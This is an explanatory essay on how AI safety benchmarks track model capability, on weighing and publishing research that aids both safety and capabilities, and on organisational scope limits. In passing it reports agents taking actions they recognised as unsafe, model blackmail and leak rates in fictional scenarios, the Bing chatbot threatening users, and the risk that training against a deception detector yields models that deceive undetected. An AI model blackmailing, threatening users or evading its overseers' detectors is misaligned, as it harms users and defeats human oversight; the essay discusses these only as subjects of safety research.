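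Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with models' general capabilities. They included GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on work that people cannot easily check. But scores on these two benchmarks mostly reflected how well the models answered hard questions.

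In the ethics tests, more capable models scored higher on knowing what people consider wrong but worse on tests of how they behave, such as the sycophancy test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a later survey of 40 benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), describes a similar gap. In several of the benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. An organisation that reports only a model's moral knowledge may therefore miss problems in how the model behaves.

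Small choices about scoring changed the results a lot. When chat models answered the TruthfulQA questions in their own words and a judge scored only truth, the correlation with capability was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative. A model that replies "I have no comment" to everything counts as truthful, and a weak model can do that as well as a strong one.

The clearest case is calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues correlated two common measures of it with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of with the capabilities score. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a refinement term, which is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct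 answers at each level of confidence.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% confident, and another is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both have zero calibration error. But the refinement term of the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger. Lower is better, so the stronger model gets a much better score for being right more often.

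Ren and colleagues add that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration techniques on one model and is misleading only when comparing different models. A benchmark with a high capabilities correlation can therefore still be useful for testing a method, provided researchers keep the underlying model the same. But people forget to do this. Early researchers on image corruption used metrics that controlled for capability, and later ones drifted to metrics that did not. Similarly, BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Model developers, including Google DeepMind, reported the clear-answer scores as safety results anyway. Those scores had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous questions. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer metrics that control for capability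 by design, such as RMS calibration error, to norms about how to use a metric.

### Newer benchmarks and models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) is close to a replication with newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored almost the same and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings.

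The models' rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with their rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to score worse. Desai and colleagues got broadly the same results when they separately analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after. The general pattern from 2024 therefore seems to have lasted, although the individual percentages describe models that few people still use.

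They also retested BBQ, a bias benchmark. One of its questions mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together, and the model has to choose which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model.

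Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often gave conflicting results, especially those for bias and for refusing harmful requests. Ren and colleagues had not looked for this disagreement, which may matter more. Two benchmarks produced more similar model rankings if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a concept, particularly when a language model judged the answers. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. But a safety team that improves its score on one such benchmark cannot assume that it would have improved on another.

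The evidence on agents is thinner. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks with their scores on MMLU and GPQA. In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Models' ability to identify both kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but their ability to recognise the safe ones had a correlation of only 0.16. Two defensible ways of scoring the same answers therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether R-Judge tracks capability.

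The figure of 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off also disappeared as they added models. Among the first seven, models that were better at recognising safe records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 with those seven models and 0.02 with 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. This is a good reason to distrust any capabilities correlation based on a handful of models, including the six in the example above.

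Researchers don't yet know whether more capable agents behave worse. Some benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* gave early signs that they do. Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. This rate had a correlation of −0.44 with capability among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, a difference that could be due to chance.

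They also found that models with similar capability scores from different companies differed in safety. Among companies with at least three models, the company that built a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail rankings and over half in the jailbreak resistance rankings. They caution that this does not establish a cause, because the knowledge tests may miss relevant abilities and each company contributed few models. Still, the differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that models become safer simply by being scaled up.

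### What a capabilities correlation cannot settle

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that announced the 2024 results, drew several objections. One reader argued that a correlation across models reflects the history of AI development more than it reflects the benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable, and developers have had more safety research to apply to them. Capability and safety would then rise together even if capability itself did nothing for safety. If developers started to remove weapons knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlation for biosecurity could turn positive without any change to the test. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models with extra safety training.

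In the discussion under the post, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the correlation does not show cause, depends on which models and capability tests are included, and may not hold for later models. The researcher defended it as a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought it made most sense among models trained with similar techniques or from the same family.

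That reply is reasonable for a funder choosing between research areas, but it is little help to a team that wants to know what its own technique did, which only an experiment can show. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to test benchmarks by experiment too. Researchers change a model's personality traits and check that its MMLU score stays the same. If its safety score changes, the safety benchmark is probably measuring something besides raw ability.

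Another reader pointed out that a correlation does not show the size of the effect. Suppose a benchmark ranks every model in exact order of capability, but the worst scores 90.1 and the best 90.6. The correlation is 1, yet no company could advertise half a point as a breakthrough, and a safety method that added 5 points would stand out. The reader proposed reporting how much scores vary across models, or using the slope alone. A co-author agreed that variation was a more natural way to express the point, and said the team had used correlations mainly to have one standard figure for every benchmark.

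A low capabilities correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues warn. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues found a less obvious failure in R-Judge. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, and about 52.7% of its alarms are correct. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although each could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

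When a safety score has a strongly negative correlation with capability, a developer can cheat in a different way, by making the model weaker. Ren and colleagues considered the biosecurity test unlikely to be useful for safetywashing because capability gains lower the score. They do, but a model that knows little about anything does well on the test, and so would a clumsy safety technique that damaged the model's general knowledge of biology. AgentHarm has a related problem, since an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Of the 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 24 measure only safety.

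The formula for differential gain handles this case. Suppose that models by default lose 2 safety points for each capability point they gain. A technique that raises safety by 10 points and lowers capability by 5 has a differential gain of 10 − (−2 × −5) = 0, so the developer could have got the same result by using a weaker model. If it lowers capability by only 1 point, the differential gain is 8. But a technique that raises capability by 4 points and leaves safety unchanged also gets 0 − (−2 × 4) = 8. Some people would count that as progress because safety would have fallen by default, but it would fail the rule against capabilities externalities. A team should therefore report the capability change as well as the differential gain.

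The hardest disagreement is over how to treat safety properties that improve with scale. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should mostly leave these properties alone, since larger models will improve them anyway, and work on problems that will remain or get worse. They named this argument after Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake cleverer ones that don't. They worry that safety researchers may have only a small computing budget at a critical time and could waste it on work equivalent to making models smarter.

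This seems like sound advice about where to put the next unit of effort. But a rising trend does not show that a property will become good enough in time, and people use the models in the meantime. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level of reliability is sufficient where failure would be permanent, and that each additional nine of reliability stays valuable. If scale takes a model from 90% to 99% reliability when its users need 99.999%, someone still has to close the gap.

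*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* also concedes that a benchmark highly correlated with capability might miss ways in which the property it is supposed to measure could diverge from capability. It notes that correlations change, too. TruthfulQA seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models, and the same shift might be expected for sycophancy. A funder who had dropped every highly correlated topic in 2024 might have dropped truthfulness because the test for it was poor.

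For the same reason, Ren and colleagues overreach when they call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research. They show that verbal arguments are bad at predicting how safety benchmarks correlate with capability. For example, similar arguments support all research on resistance to attacks, yet an older test with misleading language puzzles had a correlation of 81.5% and a test with automatically generated jailbreaks had one of −28.4%. But a theorist who worries about deception by very capable models could accept all the paper's numbers and still object that none of the benchmarks tests for it.

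They would like researchers to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that ordinary progress improves those properties too. Such a technique would be a success by their own account, even though it would raise a benchmark's capabilities correlation.

### What a results report should contain

A reader who wants to judge a claimed safety improvement needs enough information to redo both measurements. A good report would include:

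- **The exact models and test conditions.** *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics report on AI capabilities, proposes reporting standards for model versions and elicitation methods, meaning how the testers got the model to perform.
- **Safety and capability scores before and after.** They should come from the same starting model, with a comparison run that had equal extra training, and from enough repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.
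- **More than one capability test.** Tests should cover reasoning and action as well as knowledge. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, review evidence that some capability scores are inflated because test questions or their solutions had leaked to the models, so the report should also explain how the team checked for leaks.
- **The default slope and the differential gain.** The team should list the models behind the slope and show whether the conclusion survives a steeper or shallower one.
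- **The benchmark's capabilities correlation.** This should come with the list of models, the spread of their safety scores and, where there are enough models, separate figures for each family. The team should recalculate it when training techniques change.
- **The scores of some trivial strategies.** Refusing every request, flagging everything as unsafe and answering at random are cheap to test. The report should also give false alarms and missed cases separately, as Wang and colleagues advise.
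- **A second safety benchmark with a different format.** If the first used a language model as judge, the second should not. A method that makes models refuse more should also face a test of whether they now refuse harmless requests.
- **An attempt at the capability use that the reviewer predicted.** The team should report the result even if the method failed as a safety technique, since a failed safety project can still have made models more capable.

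## Deciding whether to do and publish mixed-purpose research

When a project would improve both safety and general capabilities, an organisation can do it openly, do it privately, or not do it. People with the same worries about AI have chosen differently in similar cases, often because they made different guesses about what others would do.

### What the choice depends on

Suppose a safety group invents a training technique that would make AI progress 2% faster, and a developer would have found the same technique six months later. Publishing it now speeds up progress only during those six months, so later systems arrive sooner by 2% of six months, or about four days. If nobody else would have found it for five years, they arrive about five weeks sooner.

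Someone who dismisses the harm from advancing capabilities because others would soon have done the work anyway should also discount the safety benefit. In that case, safety researchers gain only a head start, which is valuable only if they have a use for it.

A developer may be able to use a result immediately, or only after years of further work. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, illustrated the difference with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that an engineer knows how large the rounding error can be. It does not speed up the calculation, and Soares thought that anyone who discovered something similar about AI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, although it cannot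 by itself recognise a cat in a photograph. Soares thought MIRI's theories might resemble either one, and that it was very hard to tell in advance. He added that this matters less if very powerful AI is close, because capability researchers then have less time to build on a new theory.

Secrecy also hinders independent safety researchers more than large developers. A large developer can often rediscover a withheld idea, while an independent researcher usually lacks the staff and computing power to do so. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?*, a forum post, asks whether outsiders have already fallen too far behind, and suggests that one or more safety labs could share private work under confidentiality agreements.

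Capability researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers, and people have used this to argue both for and against publishing. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 forum post, warned that most people who read a widely circulated paper will care more about capabilities. In the discussion under the post, one participant argued that an extra result helps a small field much more than a crowded one, so publishing helps safety catch up. Both points are reasonable, but the warning carries more weight when a developer could use the result without much further work.

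Not doing a project is the best choice more often than researchers like to admit. Stephen Casper, who contributed an opinion to the 2023 post, thought it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish, because people may copy or misuse it anyway. Nobody can take back an idea after others have read it, so a reviewer who is unsure can start with a small audience and widen it later. Soares acknowledged that waiting also leaves other researchers less time to build on the result, and that they may waste effort rediscovering it.

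### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helped turn models that only continue text into assistants that answer questions. People choose the better of two answers, many times over. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 to make AI safer, and in 2023 he defended that decision. The simplest plausible alignment strategies he knew of had people judge a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and trained the model on those judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was too expensive to work at all, so they took no interest in the deeper problems, such as a model that learns to mislead its judges. He argued that a working version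 would let researchers see real failures and move on to harder proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He also worried that a safety field that avoided everything useful would have little engineering experience when it needed some.

He thought his effect on AI progress was small. His "wild guess" was that he had sped it up by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, or a few days over the three years. He reasoned that RLHF was not yet commercially important and that companies would adopt it once it was. He added that slowing AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want would probably lead to faster and more abrupt progress later.

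A critic in the discussion that followed thought the harm was much greater. ChatGPT had just become the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and the critic thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. RLHF gave developers fine control over a chatbot, including over whether it said offensive things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. In the critic's view, safety researchers had therefore removed an obstacle to sales. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF.

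Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written sample conversations, with no reward model, would have had a very similar effect. They then found that part of their disagreement was about definitions. The critic was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed this might bring very powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks. The critic was even more worried that Google and Microsoft had started racing each other.

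When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, it insulted and threatened some users. The critic took this as a sign of how badly a product does without RLHF, though it was only a guess that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained the model poorly, since Google had got better results from a model without RLHF.

Hendrycks and Woodside would have left this area to others. They object to training models on people's preferences about everyday tasks, such as which of two summaries is better, because people prefer smarter models. They recommend teaching models about lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality, using whatever general knowledge the models already have.

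RLHF became a standard part of how companies train assistants, so Christiano was right that it would become commercially important. Whether his early work was worth doing depends more on what safety researchers did with the head start. He conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well with models as strong as GPT-3. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, but his estimate of the size needed was about a hundred times too low. Researchers could have spent those years on methods that suited small models and picked up RLHF later. These poor results weaken the case for starting early more than any estimate of ChatGPT's effect on investment does, though nobody could have been sure of them in 2017. Keeping the work secret would not have helped much, since Christiano worked at the developer that first turned RLHF into a major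 product.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The 2023 post described three ways their work could raise capabilities. A finding might improve a model directly or give a capability researcher an idea, or a good tool might let engineers test changes faster. There was little evidence at the time that this had happened. The post's writers knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. However, the researchers who wrote two capability papers confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue a pattern by finding where it appeared earlier in the text.

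This record may only reflect how little anyone understood, which is a reason for caution. One participant in the 2023 discussion was aiming for tools that would let a person read how AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses its moves, and then write ordinary code that plays as well. Anyone who understood a network that thoroughly could probably improve it too. A much weaker tool would be safe to publish but would not help much with alignment. The participant compared the field to quantum mechanics, which has no separate parts for reactors and bombs.

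The strongest argument against secrecy came from a participant who saw interpretability as a technology that improves with use. Early cars and guns improved through thousands of small changes, and so did the free software libraries that AI researchers rely on. A safety group that keeps its tools private gives up most of those improvements. In five years' time, this participant would rather have both capabilities that are six months further ahead and tools that let everyone look inside their models than have neither.

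Anthropic published more interpretability work than anyone else while also building frontier models, and the participants also disagreed about the pressures on its interpretability team. One participant guessed that the team was under a lot of pressure to help with capabilities. Another thought it chose its own directions. The first then described a milder pressure, in which researchers want to impress their colleagues, who are most excited by work connected to capabilities. This milder pressure is more plausible, and it is harder to prevent because no manager has to give an instruction.

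By 2026 the dispute had become more concrete, because companies were selling interpretability and proposing to use it in training. Early that year Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, set out a plan for using interpretability to guide what models learn, which it called "intentional design". The appeal is that a developer who can see what a training run is teaching a model can correct faults before the model reaches users.

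Critics worried more about losing a test for deception than about advancing capabilities. If a developer rewards a model whenever a detector finds no sign of deception inside it, the model can earn the reward by being honest or by deceiving in a way that the detector misses. The detector's later readings are then less informative, and the developer may have no independent way to find out which happened. The 2023 post had warned that companies might train against published detectors and recommended holding some tests in reserve. A developer can still use interpretability in training if it keeps other detectors out of training and uses them to check the final model. A company that sells the training method has a commercial reason to skip this check, so its customers should ask about it.

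Different interpretability projects deserve different decisions. According to the 2023 post, publishing another example of a known kind of internal mechanism is very low-risk, and publishing work on detecting what a model represents is fairly low-risk. Basic discoveries, such as how a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, are riskier in the post's assessment because they could lead to more efficient designs.

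### Tests of dangerous and autonomous abilities

Developers and the governments that may regulate them need to know whether a model can help build a weapon or carry out AI research by itself. A public test lets outsiders check a company's claims and compare models. It also gives developers a set of automatically scored tasks, which they can use to train a model to do those tasks better.

The risk that developers will use a published safety test to improve the ability it measures depends on what that ability is. Few customers want a model that is better at making biological weapons, so developers have little reason to pursue a high score on a test of that ability. Publishing the questions is still risky, mainly because an attacker might learn something from them. Developers have more reason to pursue high scores on tests of autonomy, such as whether a model can work alone for a day, because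 customers pay for the same ability that worries safety researchers.

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024), for example, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. OpenAI presented it partly as a way to track whether models were becoming able to do AI research by themselves, and released the code. Other teams then used it as a target, building research agents to compete for the top of its public leaderboard. The effect on the pace of progress may be small, because developers had plenty of other programming tests and would probably have competed on one of those if OpenAI had kept the benchmark private.

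Those who publish such tests can reasonably reply that secret tests have worse problems, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the tasks are too easy or the testers gave up too soon. An evaluator can get most of the benefit of both approaches by publishing the method, some sample tasks and the results, and keeping the other tasks private. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests something similar for sensitive figures about how far companies have automated their research. Companies could share these figures only with outside auditors or key officials, and governments could publish totals for the whole industry.

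### Automated safety research

The same AI agent can look for ways to make a model more honest and ways to make it train faster. An organisation that builds such agents for safety research has therefore also built much of what it needs to automate capability research.

The case for building agents that do safety research is that companies are already automating AI research. If agents speed up capability work while people still do safety work by hand, safety falls behind. There is also evidence that agents can do some of the safety work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

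An agent can try hundreds of methods if it can measure which ones worked, but safety is often hard to measure. The same difficulty seems to affect how well AI systems judge research ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* mentions a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. The best model did only modestly better than chance on the pairs of safety proposals in *TASTE*. The experiments differed, so the comparison is rough, but both results fit the worry that automation will help capabilities more than safety.

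Suppose, for example, that a company spends 80% of its research effort on capabilities and 20% on safety, and agents then triple the output of each hour of capability work but raise the output of safety work by only 50%. Safety's share of total output would fall from 20% to about 11%. To restore it to 20%, the company would have to raise safety's share of effort to a third. These figures are invented, but a company could measure its own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends testing agents on both kinds of research and surveying staff about how much faster they work. Randomised trials, in which some researchers have to work without AI, would give better evidence but take more resources. Companies could also track how they divide computing power and researchers between safety and capabilities.

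Faster capability work does not have to make the world less safe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that automation could help defenders more than attackers in some areas. For example, defenders benefit first if AI learns to forecast attacks before it learns to help people carry them out. Agents also leave detailed records, which makes their work easier to inspect than a person's, but they can produce more code and experiments than anyone has time to check. People freed from routine tasks by automation could spend the extra hours on checking or on more capability research.

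The argument for automated safety research therefore holds only if an organisation commits enough computing power and staff to the safety agents before it learns how useful the same agents would be for other work. OpenAI reportedly did not keep such a commitment to its Superalignment team.

### Three approaches to publication

A safety organisation that makes these decisions one at a time will face the same arguments repeatedly, usually when someone is keen to publish. Some organisations have written general rules instead.

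In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular safety benefit. It called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research. One reason was the risk of helping capabilities. Another was that researchers who knew they would have to publish had been avoiding whole lines of thought that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at private retreats, where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private. The policy let them explore an idea before deciding whether to share it. Soares also thought that few outsiders were getting much from MIRI's half-finished theories, and that explaining them took a lot of time.

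MIRI listed the drawbacks of secrecy in advance. It expected to find it harder to attract and assess recruits, raise money and get useful criticism, and to do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere. It also expected secrecy to be a nuisance to administer. MIRI thought these drawbacks would be substantial but still predicted that its research would go faster overall.

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that MIRI's experiment with secrecy would be useful if only because it would show other organisations what happens (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, a flawed theory or the difficulty of the subject. MIRI had no comparison group, so nobody can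 say whether it would have done better by working openly. But secrecy made the failure less useful to others. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or why it didn't work. Other groups may therefore repeat its mistakes.

At the end of 2020, MIRI still kept most of its research private by default, though it published some theoretical work. It then scaled back its alignment research, and in 2023 it turned mainly to policy and public communication. MIRI has to publish to persuade governments and the public, so the 2018 rule can now apply to only a small part of its work, even if it is still formally in force.

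The alignment start-up Conjecture wrote a more detailed rule, its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers information that could speed up the development of very powerful AI. The policy's main argument for secrecy within the company is that each person's small chance of leaking adds up across a group. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance.

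Conjecture therefore labelled every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities had to start as secret. A private project could become public only if everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it released the policy. Staff could not even reveal that the company was interested in a known method for training models faster, because this might draw attention to the method. Conjecture would dismiss anyone, including its leaders, who leaked deliberately, but would treat honest mistakes differently.

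Conjecture's policy was easier to apply than MIRI's because it specified who had to agree to what. It also put a great deal of trust in the infohazard coordinator, Connor Leahy, who also ran the company. He had access to every secret, settled most disputes and decided whether a leak was deliberate. He had to justify refusing to make a project secret, but the policy gave outsiders no way to check whether a secret project served safety. Staff usually avoided writing about secret projects, so colleagues could not easily learn from them or notice that two teams were doing the same thing. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. Following such a policy leaves few public traces, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company still does.

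The 2023 post on interpretability proposed voluntary guidance. Researchers would send work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first, and publish low-risk work widely. The possible audiences, from smallest to largest, were readers of a private document, an AI safety forum, a preprint server and a major conference. Established researchers would lose little, since they already receive each other's drafts, but newcomers would lose access to some of the best work. It was also unclear how a trusted group could work across several organisations. When one participant asked about this, the person who had suggested keeping work within a group could not describe such a group, but wondered about a preprint site with approved readers and legal agreements not to use the work for capabilities.

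The guidance was voluntary, and there is no record of who followed it. Interpretability researchers still publish a great deal, and nobody knows how much they have withheld. Anthropic's approach was more formal than the post's but less restrictive than MIRI's. According to a statement quoted in *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, Anthropic treated no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and formally reviewed difficult cases. This approach avoids needless secrecy but depends heavily on the judgement of people who work for a frontier developer.

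Most safety organisations would probably do better with publication defaults that vary by type of work than with any blanket rule. They should publish negative results and evidence of danger unless someone gives a specific reason not to. They should first share new training methods and basic theories with a small audience and set a date to reconsider, because temporary restrictions otherwise tend to become permanent.

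### A decision table for automated research

Suppose a nonprofit has built agents that find ways to make models less deceptive. It has to decide whether to continue and what to release. The table lists the considerations that would favour each choice and how those considerations apply to the agents themselves.

| Question | Do it openly | Do it privately | Leave it | The nonprofit's agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
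| Who else would do it, and when? | Others will publish it soon | Others are well behind | Others will do it soon, and safety researchers can wait | Frontier developers are building their own, but smaller ones may be behind |
| How much does safety depend on it? | A lot, and many groups need it | A lot, but a few groups could use it for everyone | Little, or other projects would do as well | Possibly a lot, if AI comes to do most AI research |
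| How directly could developers use it? | Only after much more work | Quickly | At once, and secrecy would probably fail | Quickly, by giving the agents different tasks |
| Whom would secrecy slow more? | Safety researchers | Developers | Secrecy would not help either way | Safety researchers and smaller developers |

The answers favour continuing but keeping the agents private at first. The nonprofit could give selected safety groups access under an agreement that forbids capability research, which would prevent most of the harm that secrecy does to them.

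The nonprofit should decide separately whether to publish the methods the agents discover. A technique that makes models less deceptive is much less useful to a capability researcher than the system that found it, and every developer should be able to apply it. The nonprofit should first measure how the technique affects general capabilities and try the most valuable capability use its reviewers can think of. If neither test shows much gain, it should publish the technique along with the agents' failed attempts. If the technique makes training substantially more efficient, the nonprofit should share it with the same selected groups first.

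The nonprofit should stop if it cannot keep the agents on safety work. That could happen if a funder or commercial partner gained the right to use the agents for any purpose, or if the nonprofit found from its own records that most of the agents' computing time was going to projects a capability team would have chosen.

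## Writing limits on an organisation's work

The nonprofit in the last example should stop if a funder gains the right to use its agents for any purpose. Stopping will be easier for its managers if they wrote that condition down before the funder made an offer. A **scope limit** is a written rule that bars an organisation from certain work or allows it only under stated conditions. Founders can put one in an organisation's constitution, and funders can put one in a grant agreement. The biggest decision for both is whether the organisation may train frontier models.

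### Whether to train frontier models

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued for training frontier models because some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers without such models might spend years on the wrong problems. Anthropic also expected a frontier developer to have more influence over government policy and industry norms. It acknowledged a trade-off, since the same work could speed up a dangerous technology.

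Paul Christiano's experience with debate supports the claim about large models, because he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about a hundred. But researchers who need a large model don't always have to train it themselves. The claim about influence is harder to test, since nobody can observe how other companies would have behaved without Anthropic.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is sceptical of this reasoning. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He said competition pushes them towards seeing their own work as inherently beneficial, which he called motivated cognition and said he had experienced in his own research. He may be right about the psychology, but a belief held for self-serving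 reasons can still be true.

Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They intended to treat safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together, advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A safe superintelligence would be the company's only product, so it would not have to rush out other products in the meantime. Sutskever moderated this single-product plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually and letting people see it early.

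SSI's plan frees the company from customer pressure, though investors who have put in billions of dollars will presumably want a return. The promise to keep safety ahead of capability is a greater difficulty. The founders gave no measure of either when they announced the company, so an outsider could not tell whether they were keeping the promise.

LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit in Montréal, is trying to build a highly intelligent but non-agentic system, one that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. LawZero therefore deliberately advances one kind of capability and tries to leave out the kind it considers most dangerous.

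Others think that safety organisations should not build frontier systems at all. They are usually answering some version of the argument that somebody will build very powerful AI, that it would be better if careful people built it, and that careful people must therefore race to build it first. Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply, that safety researchers can let others build the stronger models and then study those, applies here too. Joining a race may also make a careful group less careful, because competition leads teams to cut corners.

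Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, who wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. Frontier developers hope their models will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to build before someone has solved them.

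One organisation's restraint probably won't slow frontier AI development much. By one estimate, if the whole United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A single company that abstained would presumably gain less. A founder might still abstain to avoid adding another competitor or to remain an independent critic.

Training frontier models seems most justified for research that needs access to a training process that developers keep private. That need is a weaker reason to start another frontier company, because existing developers could give researchers access at much lower cost. Most safety nonprofits can't afford a frontier training run. They should probably forbid themselves one now, while they have nothing to lose by it, because a large donation could quickly make one affordable.

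### Five kinds of limit

Few organisations can manage with a single rule. The main kinds of scope limit fail in different ways, as these invented examples show.

| Limit on | Example | What an outsider could check | How capability work could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | All research must aim to reduce harm from AI | Project proposals | Almost any improvement to a model prevents some harm |
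| Activity | No training models to act on their own | Code and training records | Another group adds the ability to act |
| Capability or computing power | No training run above a set size | Computing bills and logs | Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power |
| Customer | No paid work for frontier developers | Contracts and accounts | A permitted customer passes the results on |
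| Use of results | No use in training more capable models | Licences | A licensee breaks the terms in private |

Purpose limits are the easiest to agree on, since nobody at a safety organisation objects to reducing harm. But they are the hardest to enforce, for the same reason that a project's aim is a poor test at the proposal stage. A limit on customers suits a research group worried about becoming a contractor, but it would stop an outside evaluator from doing its job. Limits on computing power are easy to check but barely constrain a group that works on theory. Such a group needs a rule about publication or use, because its main risk is what other people do with its ideas.

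### MIRI's draft agreement as a model

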